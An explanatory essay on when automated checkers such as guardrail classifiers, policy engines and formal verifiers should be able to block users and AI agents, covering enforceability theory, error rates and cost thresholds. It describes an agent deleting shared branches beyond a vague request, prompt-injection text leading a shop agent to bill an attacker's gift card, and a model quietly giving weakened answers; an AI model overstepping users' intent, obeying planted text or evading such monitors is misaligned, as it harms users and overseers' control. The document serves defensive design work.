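# When Automated Checkers Should Be Able to Block Users and AI Agents

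## What it means for a checker to hold a veto

An automated checker is software that examines a proposed action or request and returns a verdict before the action or request takes effect. Hospitals run checkers in the systems doctors use to order drugs, factories build them into the guards around machines, and aircraft have them in their flight controls. Software companies now add them to AI models that the public uses directly and to AI agents, which are models that pursue a task by calling tools, for example to run commands or change records. Some checkers only keep a record or warn. Others can stop a person or an agent, and designers in each field have had to decide when a stop should be binding, who may lift it, and what happens when the checker is wrong.

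Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist both on a programmer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. Anthropic has since built a checker that examines such commands before they run, and it intends the checker to block this one because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

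Anthropic is the provider, the company that supplies the model. The deployer is the organisation that configures the tool, for instance by listing the servers it trusts. Anthropic filled both roles in this incident, but most of its customers are only deployers. The user is the person who set the task, the agent is the model that turned the task into commands, and the checker is a second model that receives the user's messages and the proposed command. The checker may well be wrong. Perhaps the user did want the shared branches deleted, in which case the checker has obstructed the person it serves.

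### Kinds of checker and where they sit

The branch checker is a guardrail classifier, which uses a trained model to judge whether an input, output or action is disallowed. Anthropic also runs classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems, trained from a written collection of rules, that detect requests for hazardous biology. A classifier can cover requests that nobody foresaw in detail, but it wrongly blocks some requests and wrongly allows others. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary so that some requests that are very likely benign are blocked.

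A policy engine evaluates written rules and gives the same verdict for the same inputs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one that sits between an agent and its tools. In one example, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. The engine denies a call if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it, even when another rule permits it.

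A formal verifier proves or disproves that an action or program satisfies a mathematically stated property. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for retail, airline and telecom agents in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They proved that their program allows a tool call only when the call satisfies the mathematical meaning of the rules. In their worked example, text planted in a tool's output leads a shop's agent to try to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The verifier denies the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the account. Lean checks the proofs once, when the authors build the policy, so to the agent the system behaves much like a policy engine.

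Developers can combine written rules with classifiers. Under AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a written rule can use a classifier's score as one of its inputs, such as the likelihood that a prompt contains an attack. The rule treats equal scores the same way, but errors in the score can still make its verdict wrong.

A checker's position limits what it can stop. OpenAI's guide for agent developers, *Guardrails and human review*, distinguishes input guardrails, which check a request before the main model runs, from tool guardrails, which check individual tool calls, and output guardrails, which check the final answer. An input guardrail would probably have allowed "clean up old branches", and an output guardrail would have checked the agent's report after the branches were gone. Only a check on the delete command could have saved them. In a chain of several agents, OpenAI's input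 guardrails run only for the first agent and its output guardrails only for the one that produces the final output, so the company advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Developers can also save time by running an input guardrail in parallel with the main model, but the agent may then start work before the check finishes.

OpenAI distinguishes human review from guardrails, which validate automatically and can end the run. Human review pauses the run while the software records the pending tool call instead of executing it, and the same run resumes once the application approves or rejects the call. Despite the name, the decision doesn't have to come from a human, because OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give the approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in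 OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a second agent can review the requests that a user would otherwise have to approve. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent may act without asking. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

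### From logging to blocking

Checkers differ more in what their verdicts do than in how they reach them. From the least binding to the most, the possible verdicts are these:

1. Log. The action proceeds and the checker records what it would have done. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes rules that the engine evaluates on live traffic without enforcing them. The engine counts the requests on which each rule would have changed the decision, and an administrator can use that count to decide whether to enforce the rule.
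2. Warn. The action proceeds with a notice attached. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a second agent, the checker reviews that agent's actions at the end, and Anthropic chose to put a security warning on top of a suspicious result rather than discard it.
3. Ask a person. The action waits. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance* this is the default for tools that write or delete: the user gets a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject.
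4. Fall back to a weaker model. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged request runs again on a less capable Opus model, and a notice tells the user about the switch.
5. Block with override. The action stops, and someone who has the right to do so can let it proceed.
6. Block without override. Anthropic lets an organisation put deny rules into centrally managed settings. They stop an action before the classifier examines it, and no user can lift them. An administrator can rewrite such a rule, but that changes the policy for all later actions too.

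One real verdict fits badly on this scale because how much a verdict withholds is separate from whether the affected person learns of it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 answered certain requests with deliberately reduced effectiveness, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It has since switched to visible fallbacks, and now lists some work on frontier language models among the areas where they occur. A weakened answer withholds less than a refusal, but users who don't know about a restriction cannot contest it, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. The hidden restriction therefore limited them more than an open refusal would have.

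A veto is a verdict that stops an action and that the blocked party cannot override alone. Logging and warning are not vetoes because they don't stop the action. When a checker only requires a person's consent, that person holds the veto. Fallback, which automatically switches a flagged request to a weaker model, is a veto on using the stronger one. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the flagged request then stays blocked, and they can only edit it or manually send it to a weaker model.

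Two terms from hospital software classify blocks by who can override them. A soft stop is a warning or block that the person warned can dismiss. A hard stop is a block that nobody can pass, or that opens only with a third party's permission. A checker holds a veto only if it can impose hard stops. Medical authors use the terms less strictly. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a hard stop may give way once the user has taken a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert to which the prescriber must respond before moving on. A doctor could satisfy that second definition with one click, which would make the alert a soft stop in the sense used here. Because definitions differ, figures on how well "hard stops" work are hard to compare.

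### Neighbouring powers and hard cases

A veto can only keep things as they are. The branch checker can keep the branches in place, but it cannot choose a better set to delete. A veto is stronger than advice, which the recipient can ignore, and weaker than active takeover, such as a car braking by itself in place of the driver. Sankar and colleagues built a component that comes close to takeover. If an agent with 40 units left in its budget tries to spend 70, the component can search for a permitted alternative and propose 40. In their experiments, the system remained a veto because the agent received only a hint and the rule it had broken, and had to issue a new call itself. If the system had sent the corrected payment on its own, it would have been acting in the agent's place. Leaving things as they are can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*,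 a systematic review, mentions an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

Setting the options is harder to tell apart from a veto. GitLab lets administrators mark a tool as always denied, after which the agent never sees the tool and the user never gets a prompt. On AWS, the agent's tool list likewise omits any action that the rules would always deny. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool hides it from the agent, while a narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Hiding a tool limits the options but is not a veto, because the agent never proposes an action for the checker to judge. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* draws a similar distinction for hospital systems. It covers three studies in which a hospital removed the option to order certain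 tests, and it adds a category called "restriction of choice" because the existing classification had no place for them.

A veto leaves a record of denials that people can count and dispute, whereas a missing tool may leave no record of the legitimate work it prevented. GitLab keeps a partial record, because an agent whose plan requires the missing tool receives an error citing governance policy.

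The same block can be a veto over the agent and only a soft stop for the user. Claude Code sessions in a terminal now start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews commands in the user's place. The user can switch to manual approval with a key press, or open the list of blocked actions and approve one for another attempt. The user can also clear many blocks by naming the exact action and its target, though a general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough. The agent can do none of this, and the classifier blocks commands that the agent would use to change its own permissions.

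Even the rules that Anthropic labels "hard deny" give the checker a veto over the agent but not over the user. No statement of intent overrides them in auto mode, but the user can leave that mode and answer the ordinary prompt. The centrally managed deny rules apply in every mode, so they bind the user as well.

The last hard case is an approval prompt that nobody reads. Formally, the user can veto each command. If the user approves without looking, the prompt only delays the action by a second and logs it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual prompts, and Trębacz and colleagues list approval without full understanding among the dangers of asking too often. But a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove inattention, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and should be approved. Finding out whether a user reads prompts carefully requires the same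 measures as judging a checker.

### Measuring a checker's errors

Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, that ten of them are harmful, and that a checker blocks twelve.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Let through | 2 | 986 | 988 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the checker blocks, 8 in 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, 4 in 990, or about 0.4%. The positive predictive value is the share of blocked actions that are harmful, 8 in 12, or about 67%.

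These invented numbers are close to real ones. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for the branch checker on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The checker caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped the user's wishes. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

The positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the checker. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, a checker with the same catch rate and false positive rate still blocks about four harmless actions, and only about one block in six is justified. Clinicians face a similar problem. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites findings that alerts in ordering systems have a low positive predictive value and that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides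 may have been correct. The base rate also affects how to interpret approvals of permission prompts. A user who judged all 1,000 actions in the table perfectly would approve 99% of them, so a 93% acceptance rate is not enough to tell whether users read the prompts. Finding out would require measuring the share of harmful actions that users refuse.

All four measures require knowing which actions were harmful. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewing agent on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If every request a user approved was harmless, the false positive rate was 0.9%. But they built the reviewer partly because users approve commands they do not understand, so some of its refusals may have been right.

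## Which rules a checker can enforce, and what its verdict proves

Policy engines are deterministic and formal verifiers rely on proof, so both seem to avoid the errors that make classifiers hard to trust. One argument for giving them a veto is that their verdicts are certain, while a classifier only estimates whether an action is harmful.

The argument assumes that a checker can enforce the rules people care about, and that a verdict that is correct under the written rule is also correct about the action. In the early 2000s, computer scientists worked out which rules a checker can enforce. Whether correct verdicts lead to correct blocks is an empirical question, which several groups tested on AI agents in 2026.

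### Rules that a checker can enforce by halting

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and is about to do, but not of what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for requirements that some bad thing never happens. The bad thing need not be dangerous.

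To state this exactly, let σ be a run of the program, σ[..i] its first i steps, and P(σ) the statement that the run obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if the following holds for every run σ:

If P(σ) is false, then for some i, P(σ[..i] followed by τ) is false for every continuation τ.

A monitor that works by halting a program can enforce a rule exactly only if every violation shows within a finite number of steps and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow steps that break the rule just because later steps might correct them. But halting the program after those steps prevents every run that begins with them, so the enforcement is exact only if all those runs would have been violations.

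For a shop's agent, "never refund more than the price" is a safety property. A $60 refund on a $50 order breaks the rule at a definite step, and a checker can stop that step. But no finite record can show a violation of "every valid refund is eventually paid", because the agent could still pay tomorrow, however long the customer has waited. Halting the agent would only ensure that the refund is never paid. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken payment for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it cannot make the delivery happen, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

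A checker cannot enforce a deadline by halting the agent, because time passes anyway. This is true even though a rule such as "every valid refund is paid within ten days" is a safety property, since a violation is on record on the eleventh day. Schneider makes the same point about a guaranteed maximum waiting time for a shared resource. Being a safety property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be enforceable by halting. A deployer worried about refunds that never arrive needs a member of staff or another program to pay them.

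### Why "never leak information" needs a stricter substitute

Rules against leaking secrets are also hard to enforce, because whether a message leaks a secret depends on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been different. Suppose an agent that has read a rival's confidential bid writes "our offer stands". The message leaks nothing if the agent would have written it whatever the bid was, but it leaks a good deal if the agent writes it only when the bid is low. A monitor that observes only one run can't distinguish these cases.

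A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. If the rule covers every way of reading and sending, nothing from the file can get out in a message, but the monitor also blocks every harmless message that follows a read. At the extreme, a rule that forbids all behaviour prevents all leaks. These false positives come from replacing a rule that a monitor cannot enforce with one that it can, not from careless drafting.

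Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured the downsides such a substitute can have. Their compiler turns a written policy into a gate that accepts or refuses each tool call. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Deciding whether planted text caused an action again requires knowing what the agent would have done without it. The gate instead relies mainly on a stricter test, refusing many changes whose target, such as a payee or a chat channel, the user did not name. In the banking tasks, it also accepts payees from the account's history.

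| Simulated setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (team chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses on travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance, but the other two are not. The size of the loss depends on how often a legitimate task requires the agent to act on something it read. On the chat tasks, when one rule covered fewer kinds of target, attacks succeeded in 14.3% of trials and the agent completed 57.1% of harmless tasks. Broadening that rule stopped the remaining attacks, but it also stopped the agent from completing most of those harmless tasks.

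*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. One wrongly flagged action is enough to flag a whole run, so that figure is not comparable with a false positive rate per action. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% per action for its branch checker. At that rate, about 29% of harmless 86-action runs would contain a false alarm if the errors were independent.

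### Checkers that can edit as well as halt

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines what a monitor gains if it can do more than halt the program. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the meaning of behaviour that already obeys the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound for almost any rule.

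They compared four abstract machines, or automata, that read a program's actions and decide what to pass on:

- A truncation automaton passes each action on or halts the program. It corresponds to Schneider's monitor.
- A suppression automaton can also drop one action and let the program continue. If a user must log in with authentication, it can drop an unauthenticated login and wait for a proper one.
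- An insertion automaton can add actions or halt the program, but cannot drop an action and continue. If a passenger boards a cable car without showing a ticket, it can insert the showing of the ticket.
- An edit automaton can both drop and insert. In a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, it can hold back the taking until the payment arrives and then release both together.

A gate that blocks a tool call and returns an error to the agent is closest to a suppression automaton, because the agent keeps running.

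The extra powers don't let a monitor enforce more properties when the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each valid action before it considers the next. Under these conditions, all four automata can enforce exactly the safety properties. This is because a monitor that changes a sequence that is invalid so far can no longer pass on unchanged a longer sequence that turns out to be valid.

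An edit automaton's powers matter when the monitor may wait, or when two different sequences count as equivalent. The automaton can then enforce any rule that a computer can test, provided the run ends. It holds back actions until those so far form a valid sequence, then releases them. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* extended the theory to runs that never end. An edit automaton can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit, by holding back every action until the audit occurs. It cannot in general enforce the rule that a program eventually closes every resource it opens, because a valid program might always have at least one resource open, and the monitor might then never be able to safely release the actions it holds. The method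 also fails when an action needs a response from the outside world. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an email and still get the reply that the program is waiting for.

Most agents need the result of one tool call before they can choose the next, so a checker can seldom hold back a long series of calls and judge them together. A checker that can insert actions could pay an overdue refund itself if it had the credentials, but that would go beyond a veto.

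### Gates that improved the agents they blocked

Many company rules prohibit particular actions, so a gate can in principle enforce them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one AI model plays a customer and another serves as the company's agent. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

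The researchers wrote four gates that read the database before a change and refuse the change if it breaks a rule. One gate blocks the cancellation of a ticket that does not qualify. With the gates, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, completed 42.0% of its attempts correctly, up from 29.6%. The share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with three times as many attempts per task gave almost the same gain in correct attempts. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

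The improvement came mostly from tasks on which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks was small enough to be chance. After a refusal, the agent could look for a permitted solution, but it did not always do so. On one task it kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. The gates also gave a reason for each refusal, so part of the gain may come from that hint. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on one set of 50 tasks, so it is unclear how well the gates would work on new tasks.

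Yu and colleagues found a similar effect with rules that a language model had extracted from the policy. Their gate cut the share of the agent's changes that broke the encoded rules from 66.3% to 2.6% on the same airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the benchmark's retail tasks. Airline task success rose, although the agent made only a third as many changes as before. Retail task success did not clearly change.

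In these airline tests, a binding block often helped the agent do its job. Reddy and colleagues also tested retail tools for comparison. Those tools already rejected most forbidden requests on their own, and adding gates did not help. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a faulty gate that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted.

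That mistake is one of three ways a correct verdict can still lead to a wrong block. The written rule may differ from the intended one. The facts supplied to the checker may be false or out of date. Or the intended rule may be impossible to write in the checker's language.

### When the rule misstates the intention

Reddy and colleagues counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution made the blocked change. They audited the four gates this way, along with a fifth that they had left out of the main test.

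| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket must qualify for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Limits on basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance and fees | 42 | 2 | 5% |

All five gates are deterministic, but one was always right about cancellations and another was almost always wrong about baggage. Together they were right in 257 of 320 blocks, or 80%. The certainty of a verdict "under the rule" did not show which gate to trust.

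Rules that a language model extracts can fail more completely. Yu and colleagues had a model propose rules from the airline and retail policies, then used ordinary code to test whether each rule could work. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones as structurally defective. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past the rule. A proof that a gate implements this rule exactly would still be valid. With all the tests switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

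Other mistakes produce rules that run properly but enforce the wrong condition. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural test, but the researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In the conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

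The replay missed a subtler error. Under the airline policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, so the gate refused every use of the flight-changing tool on those bookings. But customers use the same tool to move to a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows. The replay flags a rule only if it would refuse at least 90% of the calls to some tool, and this rule refused a smaller share. A separate set of handwritten rules contained the same mistake, and all 228 airline refusals in the comparison were correct under those rules. The researchers found the error only by having a second AI model read the full policy and the conversations, then checking its objections. They identified four refusals as false.

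Schneider had already pointed out that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending, some of which may be buried deep in the system. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, also found ordinary copying errors when they audited a checklist that a language model had generated from the airline policy. The checklist stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all, and it listed three free bags for some passengers who are allowed four under the policy.

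Because a policy engine is deterministic, a wrong rule makes it refuse every customer in the same situation, however they word the request. A classifier that wrongly blocks a request may allow it when it is reworded. The policy engine's error is also easier to reproduce, so an operator who hears of one case can find the others and correct the rule.

### When the facts are false or out of date

A correct rule gives a wrong verdict if its inputs are wrong. At Warsaw, an airliner's landing logic did not register in time that the aircraft was on the ground. An agent's checker also depends heavily on where its facts come from. In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives a false account to get a cancellation. Reddy and colleagues' gate used the booking in the database, not the customer's account. The agent handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most 1 of 16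 without them. Yu and colleagues similarly let their gate use only tool results and the user's own messages, never the agent's claims.

A fact can also stop being true between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues studied agents that manage computer systems, where other people and programs change the same records. In one example, an agent has read that a snapshot of some data passed validation and is about to promote it to wider use. If the validation result changes to "failed" before the agent acts, the promotion is unsafe. If someone only updates an audit field, the record has changed but the promotion is still safe.

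The study built 16 such operations on the PostgreSQL database and compared three guards that check at the moment of writing. The first blocks the action if anything has changed since the agent looked. The second blocks it if the record has a new version number. The third rechecks the action's conditions, such as whether validation is still "passed" and policy still permits the promotion. None of the guards allowed an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted trials each. When the change was harmless, however, the first guard blocked 100% of actions, the second 80%, and the third none.

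The 80% reflects the experiment's mix of changes, because four-fifths of the harmless changes touched the record and the version guard blocks on exactly those. In practice, the rate would depend on how often the records change. The ranking of the guards is more informative than the rate, because "the record has changed" is a stricter substitute for "the action has become unsafe". It produces false positives for the same reason as the substitutes for "never leak".

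The guard that retests the conditions avoids these false positives by relying on its authors to list every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list did not cover, and the guard failed to block any of them. The timing of the check also matters. A program that checked the conditions and then wrote after a gap made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials when the researchers timed changes to fall in the gap, which was no better than having no check.

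In a replay of actions that three AI models had proposed, a version guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it relied on the version number the model reported, and in none when it relied on the number the surrounding software had recorded.

### When the checker's language cannot express the rule

Kang and colleagues sorted the 43 requirements in the airline policy by the information a checker would need. A checker can decide only 14 of them from the contents of the proposed tool call. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on information that the agent should have looked up earlier. For example, the agent must have the customer's explicit agreement before it books a flight, but the booking call is the same whether the customer agreed or not. A checker that receives only the call must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

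The researchers also worked out how much accuracy such a guard loses. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. Measured by squared error, the best possible guard that ignores the history does worse than the best guard that uses it by

E[Var(p(H, A) | A)],

which is the average variation in the right answer among histories that lead to the same call. If half of all identical booking calls follow an agreement and half do not, the loss is 0.25, the same as giving every call a 50% chance of being allowed. No amount of further analysis of the call can reduce it.

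Kang and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the policy. ToolGuard, a system by other researchers, generates program code that checks the proposed call and can look up records but does not receive the conversation. Their own PolicyGuard has a language model read the policy and the whole conversation, which makes it a guardrail classifier. Of the 50 airline tasks, 26 require the agent to make a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 13 of these in all four attempts without a guard, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with PolicyGuard. ToolGuard blocked 78.5% of that agent's attempted changes, about twice PolicyGuard's share. ToolGuard did less harm with GPT-5.4. The number of solved change tasks stayed at 5, and overall success rose because the agent refused forbidden requests more reliably.

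This is evidence against guards that have no access to the conversation, but not against deterministic guards in general. Yu and colleagues' deterministic gate uses the user's messages and stores a confirmation as a fact that its rules can test. They also built their own version of PolicyGuard's model-based verifier and ran both on the airline tasks. The agent succeeded in 47.6% of attempts with the gate and 47.2% with the verifier. It solved 32% of tasks in all five attempts with the gate and 38% with the verifier, a difference that could be due to chance. With a weaker model in the verifier, the 38% fell to 16%. The verifier also made the average conversation take 74% longer.

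Putting a conversation into a form that rules can test requires someone to settle questions that the policy leaves open. For example, the policy doesn't say whether one yes from the customer covers two announced changes. The gate requires a new yes for each change. On that reading, 66.3% of the changes the agent made without a gate broke the policy. If one yes covers everything announced, 36.8% did. A policy engine applies the chosen reading to every customer, while a language model may decide differently from one conversation to the next.

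The compiler extracted no candidate rules from two of the eight sections of the airline policy and four of the twelve sections of the retail policy. A gate allows anything its rules don't cover.

Some wrong verdicts are also easier for the people affected to recover from than others. A customer who is refused after saying yes once can say yes again, and the change goes through. The customer who wanted a better cabin on a basic economy booking couldn't change the verdict by saying anything, because the rule itself was wrong and only someone with authority over it could correct it.

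## When blocking costs less than allowing or asking

A wrongful block may delay a customer by a few seconds or make them miss a whole trip. The harm from a wrongly allowed action varies just as widely, from an overwritten scratch file to a deleted production database. Whether a flagged action should go ahead therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on how often the checker makes it.

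The standard rule for such choices is to take the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule for programs that sort cases into classes. Under this rule, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

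### The rule for a flagged action

Let p be the probability that a flagged action is harmful, H the harm it does if it is harmful and goes ahead, and C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. Asking a reviewer costs a, mostly in time and delay. The reviewer rejects a share h of harmful actions and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never rejects a harmless one. The expected losses are:

- Allow: pH
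- Block: (1 − p)C
- Ask: a + p(1 − h)H

Blocking therefore beats allowing when

H/C > (1 − p)/p.

If half of all flagged actions are harmful, blocking has the lower expected loss whenever H is larger than C. If one in ten is harmful, H must be more than nine times C. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule as a threshold on p, with blocking preferred when p is at least C/(C + H). If H is ten times C, the threshold is 9.1%.

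H and C must be measured from the same baseline, because each is the difference between the outcome of blocking an action and the outcome of allowing it. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. For a $1,000 payment, H is $1,020 and C is $40, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes 3.8%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 23%.

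### A worked example

For an agent's checker, p depends on the base rate b, the catch rate t and the false positive rate f. Substituting them turns the condition for blocking into

H/C > (1 − b)/b × f/t.

In Anthropic's tests, the branch checker caught 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. If we assume that one action in 1,000 is harmful, the checker blocks about 400 harmless actions for every 83 harmful ones, so the probability p that a blocked action is harmful is about 0.17. Blocking is then better than allowing when the harm from allowing a harmful action (H) is more than about 4.8 times the harm from blocking a harmless one (C).

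Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, but the veto would still be worth having if one harmful action did more damage than five wrongful blocks. Deleting shared branches probably meets that condition, because restoring colleagues' lost work could take hours. Anthropic estimates that a wrongful block sets the agent back by a single retry, because the agent learns why the checker blocked the action and usually finds another way.

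Reducing false positives would improve this checker more than catching more harm would. Raising the catch rate from 83% to 100% would lower the break-even point only from 4.8C to 4.0C, while halving the false positive rate would lower it to 2.4C. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, which caught 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. Those tests used different material, but at the same base rate, blocks from a checker with those error rates would be worth enforcing only when H exceeded 106C.

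A checker can be worth having and still be too strict. The branch checker has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. The fast stage alone misses 6.6% of harmful actions, compared with 17% for both stages together, but it blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. In a million actions, using it alone would stop 104 more harmful actions and about 81,000 more harmless ones than using both stages. The fast stage alone is better than no checker if H exceeds about 91C, but it is better than both stages together only if H exceeds about 780C. The figure of 104 is uncertain because it is based on a difference of five or six actions among the 52 that Anthropic tested.

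### Why the base rate matters so much

The base rate affects the break-even point more than any plausible improvement in the checker would. If one action in 100 is harmful, p rises to 0.68 and blocking is the better choice once H exceeds 0.48C, or about half the harm of a wrongful block. If one in 10,000 is harmful, p falls to 0.02 and H must exceed 48C.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that each day writes a million log records and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every trace can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

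Tests on data that contain many harmful cases can therefore make a checker look better than it is. *StepShield* (2026) compared monitors for AI agents on a test set in which 8.1% of cases involved a rogue agent. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of these cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. About 60% of its alarms were correct, so blocking would be justified if H were above 0.67C. If only one case in 1,000 were harmful, H would have to be above 59C. A pattern-matching guard caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Only 9% of its alarms were correct, compared with the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

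Few developers know how often their own agents take harmful actions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, assumes a rate of 8%. It bases this on the share of users' requests that are malicious, and acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate. A deployer can get a better estimate by labelling a random sample of its own agents' actions, but if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten harmful ones.

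Deployers can also raise the base rate of harm among the actions they check. Anthropic's tool lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without a classifier check. If those actions are seldom harmful, the actions that reach the classifier are harmful more often than the agent's actions as a whole, so a block is more likely to be right.

### When asking a reviewer is better

Asking is better than allowing when H is greater than a/(ph), and better than blocking when H is less than ((1 − p)C − a)/(p(1 − h)). It is the best option only when H is between those two values.

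Assume that C is 1 and a is 0.1, which makes a wrongful block ten times as bad as a review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides one figure for h, reporting that paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. The 90% reviewer in the table is hypothetical and included for comparison.

| Base rate | Blocking beats allowing when H exceeds | Asking is best, if the reviewer catches 13.6% | Asking is best, if the reviewer catches 90% |
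|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | H from 36 to 50 | H from 5.5 to 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | H from 4.3 to 4.9 | H from 0.65 to 42 |
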